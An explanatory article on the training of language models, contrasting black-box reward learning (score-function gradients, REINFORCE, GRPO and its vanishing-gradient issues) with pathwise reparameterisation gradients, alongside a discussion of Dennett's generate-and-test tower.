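# Black-box reward and differentiable loss in the training of language models

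## How language models are trained, and the labels of evolution and conditioning

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and a model's vocabulary usually has tens of thousands or more. To produce text, software draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Training sets these probabilities in stages that differ in the kind of correction they supply. Writers have compared training to natural selection and to animal conditioning.

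Multiplying the next-token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it, and $\theta$ are the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network (billions of them in a large model). A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs given an input is called a policy. A complete output sampled from it during training is called a rollout.

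### Loss, gradient descent and backpropagation

Improving $\theta$ requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the model is doing. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the standard way of choosing a loss with the example of a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, the chance of exactly 17 heads is $1140\,p^{17}(1-p)^3$. This is about 0.001 for a fair coin and peaks at about 0.243 when $p = 0.85$. The maximum likelihood method picks the $p$ that makes the observed data most probable. Hanada acknowledges that many people find this choice natural but that no theorem requires it.

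The coin is already a language model of a very poor sort, with two tokens, one parameter and no context. Take minus the logarithm of the likelihood, drop the constant, and the product becomes a sum:

$$L(p) = -17\log p - 3\log(1-p)$$

Each toss adds the negative log-probability that the model gave to the side that came up. Cross-entropy loss applies the same formula to tokens. It is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

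Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter, and at every step each parameter moves a little way against its slope. The coin example has one slope, $-17/p + 3/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ it equals $-28$, so the loss falls as $p$ rises. With a step size of 0.005, $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.64, then to about 0.73 and 0.79, and settles at 0.85, where the slope is zero. The same rule is used to train large models, except that each step estimates the slopes from a small random batch of data, because using the whole corpus every time would take far too much computation.

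Nobody can write out the slopes of a large network by hand in this way, because a parameter may be dozens of layers away from the loss. Backpropagation computes these slopes by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss. Suppose the input is 2, a first layer multiplies it by $w_1 = 3$ to give 6, and a second multiplies that by $w_2 = 0.5$ to give 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared-error loss is $(3 - 5)^2 = 4$.

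- The slope of the loss with respect to the output is $2(3-5) = -4$.
- For $w_2$, multiply by what $w_2$ acted on: $-4 \times 6 = -24$.
- For the intermediate value 6, multiply by $w_2$ itself: $-4 \times 0.5 = -2$.
- For $w_1$, carry that last slope one link further: $-2 \times 2 = -4$.

Calculating each slope reuses the work done for the layer after it, so one backward pass yields the slopes for all the parameters and takes not much more computation than running the network forwards. The procedure needs a derivative at every step between a parameter and the final number. Multiplication has a derivative, but a program that runs a piece of code and reports "pass" or "fail" does not.

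### The stages and their signals

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual corpus of web crawls, books and articles, and two possible tasks: predicting the next token or filling in hidden tokens. Models that write text mostly use the first task. At each position, the cross-entropy loss scores the model's prediction against the token that the document actually contains, so a page of a thousand tokens supplies roughly a thousand separate corrections.

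A pretrained model is good at continuing documents but tends not to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stops.

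Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes part of that gap. Developers collect example inputs with good responses and continue training on them. The loss does not change. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads scanned documents, writes it out as a sum over the tokens of the target response,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

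where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the examples and $x$ stands for the image and the instruction. This is next-token prediction again, on text that somebody selected because it shows the wanted behaviour.

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model writes the responses itself, and each finished rollout receives a reward, in the simplest case one number for the entire response. According to Lambert, SFT makes a per-token update towards a specific response, while training on human preferences works at the level of the response, marking some responses as better than others, and can also mark a response as one to avoid. The reward has two common sources.

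One source of reward is a reward model, a second network that stands in for human judges. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts their choices. These predictions usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$, so it depends only on the difference between the scores. Training the policy on these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is a network and therefore has derivatives, but the standard RL update uses only its scores. The score is also only a proxy for what people want, and Lambert warns that a policy can over-optimise it.

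The other source is an automatic checker, a program that compares a final answer with the known one or runs generated code against tests. Training with such a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model Mellum 2 was trained this way because a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the training data, so there was no need for a reward model, whose noise might swamp the gradient. RLVR is possible only for tasks whose answers a program can check, which include much of mathematics and programming but few tasks that require tact.

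*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) provides a documented example of how the stages of training combine. It starts with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the institute AI2, at the end of its first stage of pretraining and trains it through the remaining stages.

| Stage | Trained on | What the update works from |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | AI2's second-stage text | Cross-entropy on the next token |
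| SFT | Example conversations | Cross-entropy on the assistant's tokens only |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of answers, one preferred to the other | A loss computed from the pair |
| RLVR, in two rounds | The model's own answers to mathematics and instruction-following prompts | Ten times the checker's score, relative to other answers in the same group |

The stages do not always follow a simple order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, describes the published recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which goes SFT, RL, SFT, RL. For the second round of SFT, its developers sampled answers from the RL-trained model and kept the best ones. A stage can therefore use an imitation loss on examples from a model that rewards had already shaped, so the loss alone is not enough to identify where the text came from. For most commercial models, outsiders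 cannot check either the loss or the source of the text. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception, since its developers released every stage, checkpoint and dataset.

### Dennett's tower

The labels "evolution" and "conditioning" belong together in a scheme by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. It began with the law of effect, the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat successful actions and abandon unsuccessful ones. *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (Dennett, 1975) argues that psychology must explain intelligence without assuming any, whether in a creator or in clever little agents controlling the nervous system. Natural selection already met that standard for biology. Dennett concluded that some process of generating and testing options must underlie every adaptive improvement.

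*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) arranges the versions of this process in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor. Mutation and recombination blindly produce varied organisms, which are tested in the world, and the better designs survive. Adaptation happens only across generations, because each individual keeps the design it was born with.

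Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, can also change within a lifetime. They try a variety of actions until one works. Dennett writes in *Kinds of Minds* (1996) that they find out whether an action works "only by getting a positive or negative signal from the environment", which makes them more or less likely to repeat it. Evolution produced the reinforcers that make a signal count as positive or negative, and a creature born with them reversed would be doomed.

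This works as long as no early mistake is fatal. Popperian creatures reduce that risk by testing options internally and discarding the bad ones before they act. Dennett describes this with Karl Popper's phrase that our hypotheses "die in our stead". The creatures need some stored information about the world for the test to do better than chance. This doesn't have to be a replica of the world. A pilot can benefit from reading a good manual as well as from practising in a simulator. Dennett places Gregorian creatures above Popperian ones because they also take thinking tools from their culture, most importantly words.

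Dennett called the tower "outrageously oversimplified" in the 1994 lecture. *Comment to Clatterbuck* (Dennett, 2018) describes the four kinds of creature as cartoons or caricatures and discusses cases that fall between the second and third floors. The floors can also overlap, and *Kinds of Minds* describes human beings as Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian at once.

In the same book, Dennett groups associationism, behaviourism and connectionism (the neural-network research of the day) as "ABC learning", a simple kind of learning in which long training shapes behaviour. He describes networks that start out wired more or less at random and change with their history of reinforcement. The grouping is broad, since it includes both Pavlov's dogs, which learned that a bell precedes food, and Skinner's pigeons, which learned what to do to get food.

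Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, separates learning correlations from learning by reward. He inserts Humean creatures, which learn correlations between events they perceive, between Darwinian and Skinnerian creatures. A Humean creature could be completely blind to reward and still learn usefully that one event follows another, but it could not learn to press a lever for food. If it pressed the lever once by accident, it might come to expect food after a press, but that expectation would not make it press again. It would have to wait for another press to happen, whereas a Skinnerian creature would press again because the first press brought food.

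The biological evidence is patchy, but it suggests that classical conditioning and learning by reward are separate capacities. Experimenters have shown classical conditioning, the kind Pavlov studied, in a very wide range of animals, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Reports of learning by reward are fewer and more scattered. Some specialists doubt that experiments can cleanly tell the two apart, and Godfrey-Smith concedes the difficulty in practice while defending the distinction in principle. If he is right, the first kind of adaptation within a lifetime to evolve was, in an older pair of terms he revives, "instructive" rather than "selective", meaning that it did not work by generate-and-test. He writes about animals and draws no comparison with software, but learning which event follows which, without trying actions or receiving rewards, sounds much like next-token prediction.

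Godfrey-Smith also thinks Dennett's standard for Popperian creatures is too low. Dennett includes fish and many invertebrates because they use information from their surroundings to narrow their options before acting. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning would meet that standard. He thinks a Popperian creature should have to test internally what an action would lead to, and it is unclear whether any animals besides humans do this.

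The vocabulary has since moved back towards computing. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) restates the tower and calls its Skinnerian floor "reinforcement learning". In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) argue that universal Darwinism, which treats all growth of knowledge as variation and selection, is a better foundation for understanding AI systems than induction from data. Writers have variously described the training of language models as evolution, as conditioning, and as neither.

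According to a rival proposal, kinds of training are better classified by the information available to the parameter update than by the labels "evolution" and "conditioning". The update may have only the value of a consequence, meaning how good the output was, or it may also have the slope, meaning how the result would change if the output changed slightly.

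## The score-function gradient, which learns from the value of a reward

A checker that returns "pass" or "fail" provides no gradient, so backpropagation cannot start from the reward. The score-function gradient instead differentiates the probability of the output and uses the reward only as a multiplier.

### From expected reward to an estimate

Suppose that output $y$ earns reward $R(y)$. Training should raise the average reward over everything the policy might write for an input $x$:

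$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities, since the reward for a given text stays the same when the model changes. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ collects the slopes for all the parameters. This is exact, but nobody can compute it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are almost $10^{47}$ outputs of only ten tokens. Sampling does not help yet either, because an average over samples can only estimate a sum whose terms carry their probabilities as weights, and here the probability has turned into its own derivative.

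The log-derivative identity restores the weight. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

Substituting this into the sum gives an ordinary average over outputs, which $N$ sampled rollouts can estimate:

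$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score vector of the output $y$. Moving the parameters a small step in its direction makes $y$ more likely. The training software samples a rollout, computes its score vector, multiplies it by the reward and takes a small step along the result. A single gradient estimate can be far off, but the estimates are right on average if the rollouts come from the current model (that is, if training is on-policy).

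The derivation requires the probabilities to meet some conditions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where it fails. A number $x$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, and the quantity to average is $x$ itself. The average is $\theta/2$, so its slope is $1/2$, but the score-function formula gives $-1/2$. The formula fails because raising $\theta$ makes new outcomes possible, and samples from the old range don't include them. Language models avoid this problem because they give every token a probability above zero, at least if the sampler does not cut off the unlikely ones.

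*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) points out that the estimate needs only the sampled values of the reward, and that it remains valid when the reward jumps or the outputs are discrete. The reward can therefore come from the unit tests, proof checks and human judgements that *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the rewards for language models. Mathematically, a user's click would work equally well, counted as 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not.

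The environment can be just as opaque. Consider a model that writes a command, reads what the computer returns, and writes again. If $s_t$ is everything on the page at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what the model writes next, the probability of the whole episode is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(\text{episode}) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{=\,0}$$

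The second sum is zero because the computer's response to a given command does not depend on the model's parameters. The environment still determines which episodes are sampled, but the developer does not need to know its probabilities.

Machine learning researchers adopted this estimate fairly late. Mohamed and colleagues trace it to several groups in the 1960s, including Miller's work on stable nuclear reactors (1967) and Rubinstein's on Monte Carlo optimisation (1969). In the late 1980s Glynn, and Reiman and Weiss, developed it again for queues and called it the likelihood-ratio method. The name comes from another derivation of the same formula, which reuses old samples to predict the average under slightly changed parameters, weighting each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The gradient of that ratio at the old parameters is the score vector.

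*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) applied the estimate to neural networks under the name REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a reference value, and the characteristic eligibility is one entry of the score vector. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward, but he had no proof that learning would reach a good solution.

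### Three answers, one of them right

Suppose a model can answer a question with A, B or C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Only C earns a reward, which is 1. A network produces such probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per option, by the softmax formula $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Treating the three logits as the parameters keeps the arithmetic short. The logarithm of the probability of answer $y$ is $z_y - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its slope with respect to logit $k$ is

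$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_k} = \mathbf{1}[k = y] - p_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the sampled answer and 0 for the others. For C this gives the score vector $(0 - 0.7,\; 0 - 0.2,\; 1 - 0.1) = (-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$.

The score-function estimator multiplies the gradient of the sample's log-probability by the sample's reward. Nine times in ten, the sample is A or B, which has reward 0, so the logits don't change. One time in ten, the sample is C, and the logits move by $(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9)$ times the step size. The expected change is therefore $(-0.07, -0.02, 0.09)$ times the step size. Williams notes that, for a single unit choosing between two actions with rewards of 0 and 1, his rule coincides with an older one called "reward-inaction". The name also fits this example, since the logits change only when the sample is rewarded.

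We can subtract a reference reward, called the baseline, from each reward before multiplying. The difference is the advantage. With a baseline of 0.1, the average reward here, a wrong answer has an advantage of $-0.1$ and the right one has $0.9$.

| Sampled answer | Probability | Score vector | Update without baseline | Update with baseline 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.03, 0.02, 0.01) |
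| B | 0.2 | (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.07, −0.08, 0.01) |
| C | 0.1 | (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) | (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) | (−0.63, −0.18, 0.81) |
| Weighted average | | (0, 0, 0) | (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09) | (−0.07, −0.02, 0.09) |

Every sample now produces an update, and the average update is unchanged because the score vectors in the third column average to zero. Score vectors always do, since the probabilities sum to 1 and making some outputs more likely must make others less likely: $\sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. Any constant times the score vector therefore also averages to zero, so the baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled output.

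The baseline reduces the variance of the estimates, though only modestly in this example, where the total variance of a single-sample update falls from about 0.121 to 0.098. It matters more when all rewards are positive. If wrong answers earned 1 and the right one 2, then without a baseline seven samples in ten would push A up, and only the rarer but larger pushes from B and C together would correct this on average. An unlucky run of samples could commit the model to a wrong answer before it ever sampled C. Williams describes this danger for two-action reward-inaction, which can converge permanently on the worse action even though its expected movement is always towards the better one.

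A failed attempt provides little information, even with a baseline. After the model samples A, the logit for B rises by 0.02 and the logit for C by only 0.01, although C is correct. After it samples B, the logit for A rises most, although A is also wrong. The reward of 0 shows that the model should give the sampled answer less often, and the probability taken from that answer goes to the others roughly according to the model's existing ranking.

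### Taking the baseline from a group of rollouts

The right baseline differs from prompt to prompt, because the average reward may be 0.1 on a hard problem and 0.95 on an easy one. Williams used a running average of past rewards. He had no theory for choosing among baselines, but experiments convinced him that an adaptive one could greatly speed up learning. Later algorithms trained a second network to predict the reward. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual method for RLHF, this value network is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of extra memory and computation. It must also make a prediction at every token, although the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

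*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a language model for mathematics, replaced the value network with a simple average. Its method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The software samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores them all, and computes the advantage of rollout $i$ as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. DeepSeekMath's developers sampled 64 rollouts for each question.

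Strictly, the group mean breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled output, since it includes each rollout's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this is harmless because subtracting the group mean gives $(G-1)/G$ times the advantage computed using the mean reward of only the other rollouts, and a slightly larger step size makes up for the constant.

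Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the training maximises. Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a prompt. Bay and Yearick credit earlier work with the result that, for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whereas the plain method maximises $p$. This function has slope $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain on a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time counts about five times as much as the same gain on a prompt it solves half the time. A variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") drops the division for this reason. The extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts can be a fault or a benefit, depending on what the developer wants. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO improved results on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled on them, but the simulated prompts had one parameter each and no text.

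Rollouts in GRPO often come from a slightly older copy of the model, so working versions multiply the advantage by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. They clip that ratio to stop any single batch from moving the policy too far. DeepSeekMath also penalizes drift from a reference model. Its developers made only one update after each round of sampling. For that update, the ratio is 1 and its gradient is the score vector, so apart from the penalty and a weighting by length, the update is the score vector times the advantage, much as in the 1992 method. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the clipped objective as common to many recent algorithms.

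### One advantage for every token

A rollout may run to thousands of tokens and earn a single number. Its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so its score vector is the sum of theirs:

$$\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The same advantage multiplies every token's term in the gradient. Suppose a 500-token solution fails because of an arithmetic error at token 300. The update pushes down the probabilities of the 299 correct tokens before it with the same multiplier as the error. Deciding which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is the credit assignment problem, and the basic method does little to solve it. Williams wrote that the rule for episodes with one final reward works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times", and he was not surprised that it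 was especially slow.

The same multiplier can move tokens by different amounts. In the three-answer example, the sampled answer's entry in the score vector is one minus its probability, so the entry was 0.3 for A and 0.9 for C. A token that the model was 99% sure of has an entry of only 0.01. Routine words therefore barely move, whatever the advantage, and most of the change falls on tokens where the model could easily have written something else.

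The rest of the sorting comes from comparing rollouts. If all eight solutions open with the same sentence, that sentence has the same score vector in each, and its contributions cancel because the eight advantages sum to zero. (The original GRPO also divides by each rollout's length, which makes the cancellation inexact.) The differences between the successful and failed attempts remain. Over many groups, a bad step that appears mostly in failures will lose probability, while a good step that appeared next to it by chance will recover.

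Developers can also reward individual reasoning steps. DeepSeekMath describes a variant in which a second model scores each step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. A token is therefore rewarded or penalised for its own step and those that follow, but not for earlier mistakes. The method needs a model that can score unfinished reasoning, which is harder to build than a program that compares final answers.

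### When every rollout earns the same reward

Score vectors average to zero, so the score-function gradient equals the covariance between the reward and the score vector. If every output earns the same reward, this covariance is zero, so the expected update is zero whether that reward is high or low.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, turned this into a theorem about language models. For a prompt $x$ whose expected reward under the model is $V(x;\theta)$,

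$$\lVert \nabla_\theta V(x;\theta) \rVert \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{std}\big[R\big]^{2/3}$$

Here $L$ is the output length, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can move the logits, and the standard deviation is over the model's own outputs. When the standard deviation approaches zero, the gradient must too, even if $V$ is far below its maximum. The same paper proves a matching result for PPO. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss used in SFT has no such limit, so it need not vanish while the loss is still high.

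This situation is common in practice. A pretrained model facing an unfamiliar task may produce only equally poor answers. Razin and colleagues examined seven text-generation datasets with the older models GPT-2 and T5-base, and three of the datasets contained many prompts with almost no variation in reward and much room for improvement. RL fine-tuning did little for those prompts. Raising the learning rate, adjusting the sampling temperature and rewarding variety all failed to solve the problem. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with a near-zero gradient stays negligible beside the others. A short round of SFT worked best. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the prompts was enough for RL to reach about 95% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them. The models are small by present standards, but the theorem does not depend on their size.

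The theorem concerns the expected gradient. Real training has only a finite group to work from, and a group can be silent even when the expected gradient is not zero. Bay and Yearick give the exact form for right-or-wrong rewards. If $k$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, the GRPO update for the prompt, leaving aside clipping, the drift penalty and the weighting by length, is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\big)$$

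where $\bar{s}_{+}$ and $\bar{s}_{-}$ are the average score vectors of the correct and the wrong rollouts. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation. It peaks when half the rollouts are right, and the update is zero when all of them agree. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation makes the update for a nearly unanimous group larger than it would otherwise be, but cannot rescue a unanimous one.

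A group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. In the three-answer example $p$ is 0.1, so a group of eight has a 43% chance of containing no C and leaving the model unchanged. With 64 rollouts the chance drops to about 0.1%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. That share would differ for a stronger or weaker model, and part of it does no harm, since the model has nothing left to learn from a problem it always solves.

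Developers now often discard unanimous groups. DAPO samples extra prompts and keeps only mixed groups, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses the same filter in its mathematics training, requiring at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. This keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but it cannot produce a first success on a problem that the model never solves. Larger groups help if successes are rare but do occur. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 rollouts to come within 5% of the large-group gradient, compared with 11 for a prompt that the model solves half the time.

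Training can also reduce the variation it depends on. Li and colleagues show that updates with a positive advantage tend to lower entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, while updates with a negative advantage tend to raise it. Entropy still tends to fall under GRPO, even though its advantages average to zero. Li and colleagues attribute this to the model being more confident in its correct rollouts than in its wrong ones. If a model always writes the same answer, it always earns the same reward, which is an extreme case of Razin and colleagues' theorem.

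### Where the black box begins and ends

The reward is a black box in the sense that the update doesn't depend on why the reward had a particular value, or on what reward a slightly different output would have received. A failed unit test gives 0 whether the code lacks a bracket, uses the wrong algorithm, or is correct but the test is faulty, and a correct final answer gives 1 whether the reasoning was sound or lucky.

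Although the reward is a black box, the network is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute the score vector, which contains the exact effect of every parameter on the probability of the sampled output. Schulman and colleagues describe the usual implementation, in which the software forms a surrogate loss, $-R(y)\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, treats the sampled text and its reward as constants, and differentiates the loss as usual. RL fine-tuning therefore uses a backward pass through all the layers, just as pretraining does.

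The black box covered more of the network in early work than it does in language models. Williams began with networks in which every unit behaved randomly. His learning rule related each unit's variations to the final reward and did not use the unit's effect on other units, even those it was connected to. For each unit, most of the network was therefore part of the black box. He then showed that if only the output units are random, backpropagation can compute gradients through everything before them. A language model has this second design, since its randomness comes from drawing tokens. Its black box covers everything between drawing a token and the reward.

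A reward model is differentiable, so the developer could use its gradient, and treating it as a black box instead adds noise to the training gradient estimate. Mohamed and colleagues note that the score-function formula multiplies the score vector by the whole reward, so every part of the reward unrelated to a given parameter still adds variance to the gradient estimate for that parameter. Using the reward's gradient, where it exists, can remove those irrelevant parts.

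## The pathwise gradient, which learns from the slope of the outcome

Unlike the reward's value at a single output, its slope shows how to change the output to improve it. Using the slope requires backpropagation from the reward to the parameters, but a random draw between them blocks it. The pathwise gradient solves this by separating the randomness from the parameters.

### A random output as a fixed function of noise

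Suppose the output is a single number $x$ from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The software can draw a noise value $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then compute

$$x = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

This gives $x$ the right distribution, and for any fixed $\epsilon$, computing $x$ is ordinary arithmetic. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $x$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 raises $x$ by 0.005.

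The same step works for any output of the form $x = g(\epsilon, \theta)$, as long as the distribution of the noise does not depend on $\theta$. The parameters then no longer appear in the probabilities, so the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R(g(\epsilon,\theta))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[R'(x)\,\nabla_\theta\, g(\epsilon,\theta)\big]$$

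The first factor is the slope of the reward at the sampled output, and the second is how much that output changes with the parameters. For example, if the reward is $R(x) = -x^2$, with $\mu = \sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the output is 1.5 and the slope of the reward there is $-3$, so the pathwise estimate for $\mu$ is $-3 \times 1 = -3$. The score-function estimate from the same sample is the reward times the score, $-2.25 \times 0.5 \approx -1.13$. The true gradient is $-2$, which both estimates equal on average over many samples.

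Mohamed and colleagues credit the method to Ho and Cao, who introduced it in 1983 as infinitesimal perturbation analysis. Rubinstein later called it the "push-in" method, because it pushes the parameters out of the distribution and into the cost function. Williams mentioned it in his 1992 paper on REINFORCE as an alternative for Gaussian outputs. It became a standard tool of machine learning in 2014, when Kingma and Welling used it, calling it the "reparameterisation trick", and Rezende and colleagues used it as "stochastic backpropagation". Both names are still used.

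One of the method's two main requirements is a way to compute how a sample changes when the parameters change. Some standard samplers don't provide this directly. For example, software usually draws from a Gamma distribution by proposing values and rejecting some of them, and a rejection has no derivative. For a single continuous variable, the derivative can be computed from the cumulative probability $F$ and the density $p$ as $\nabla_\theta x = -\nabla_\theta F(x;\theta)/p(x;\theta)$, whichever sampler produced $x$.

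The reward must also be a continuous function of the parameters, with no jumps, for every fixed value of the noise. Schulman and colleagues note that it need not have a derivative everywhere, so corners are acceptable.

The pathwise gradient can give the correct slope where the score-function gradient gives the wrong one, as it does for the number drawn uniformly between 0 and $\theta$. If we write $x = \theta u$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, the derivative of $x$ with respect to $\theta$ is $u$, whose average is the correct $1/2$. The moving boundary does not bias the estimate, because each sample moves with it.

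### The same average with different amounts of noise

Where both methods apply, they estimate the same gradient. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, integration by parts turns one into the other. The score with respect to $\mu$ is $x - \mu$, and the density satisfies $p'(x) = -(x-\mu)\,p(x)$, so

$$\int R(x)\,(x-\mu)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int R(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \int R'(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

The left side is the average score-function estimate and the right side is the average pathwise estimate. (The last step would be invalid if $R$ had a jump.) Training therefore maximises the same quantity with either estimator, but the two require different information about the reward and differ in how widely their estimates scatter around the correct value.

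The difference in scatter can be very large. Suppose the output has $d$ coordinates, each drawn as $x_i = \mu_i + \epsilon_i$, where every mean $\mu_i$ is 1, and training minimises the average of the cost $C = \sum_i x_i^2$. That average is $\sum_i (\mu_i^2 + 1)$, so the correct slope for each mean is $2\mu_i = 2$.

The pathwise estimate for one mean is $2x_i = 2 + 2\epsilon_i$, which has variance 4 for any $d$. The score-function estimate, $C\epsilon_i$, also averages 2, but the moments of the Gaussian give it a variance of $4d^2 + 14d + 12$. Subtracting the mean cost, $2d$, as a baseline reduces this to $6d + 12$.

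| Coordinates $d$ | Pathwise | Score-function, no baseline | Score-function, mean cost as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 18 |
| 10 | 4 | 552 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,014,012 | 6,012 |

Only $x_1^2$ depends on $\mu_1$, yet the score-function estimate for $\mu_1$ multiplies $\epsilon_1$ by the whole cost. With ten coordinates, the cost averages 20, of which 18 comes from the other nine. Subtracting a baseline removes the average but not the fluctuations, so each irrelevant coordinate still adds 6 to the variance. The pathwise estimate excludes the other terms because their derivatives with respect to $\mu_1$ are zero. With 1,000 coordinates, the score-function estimate with a baseline needs about 1,500 samples to match the precision of one pathwise sample.

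Mohamed and colleagues show more generally that if the cost is a sum of $D$ terms, the variance of the score-function estimate can grow with $D^2$. The variance of the pathwise estimate has an upper bound set by the square of the cost's steepest slope, and for Gaussian noise that bound does not depend on the number of dimensions.

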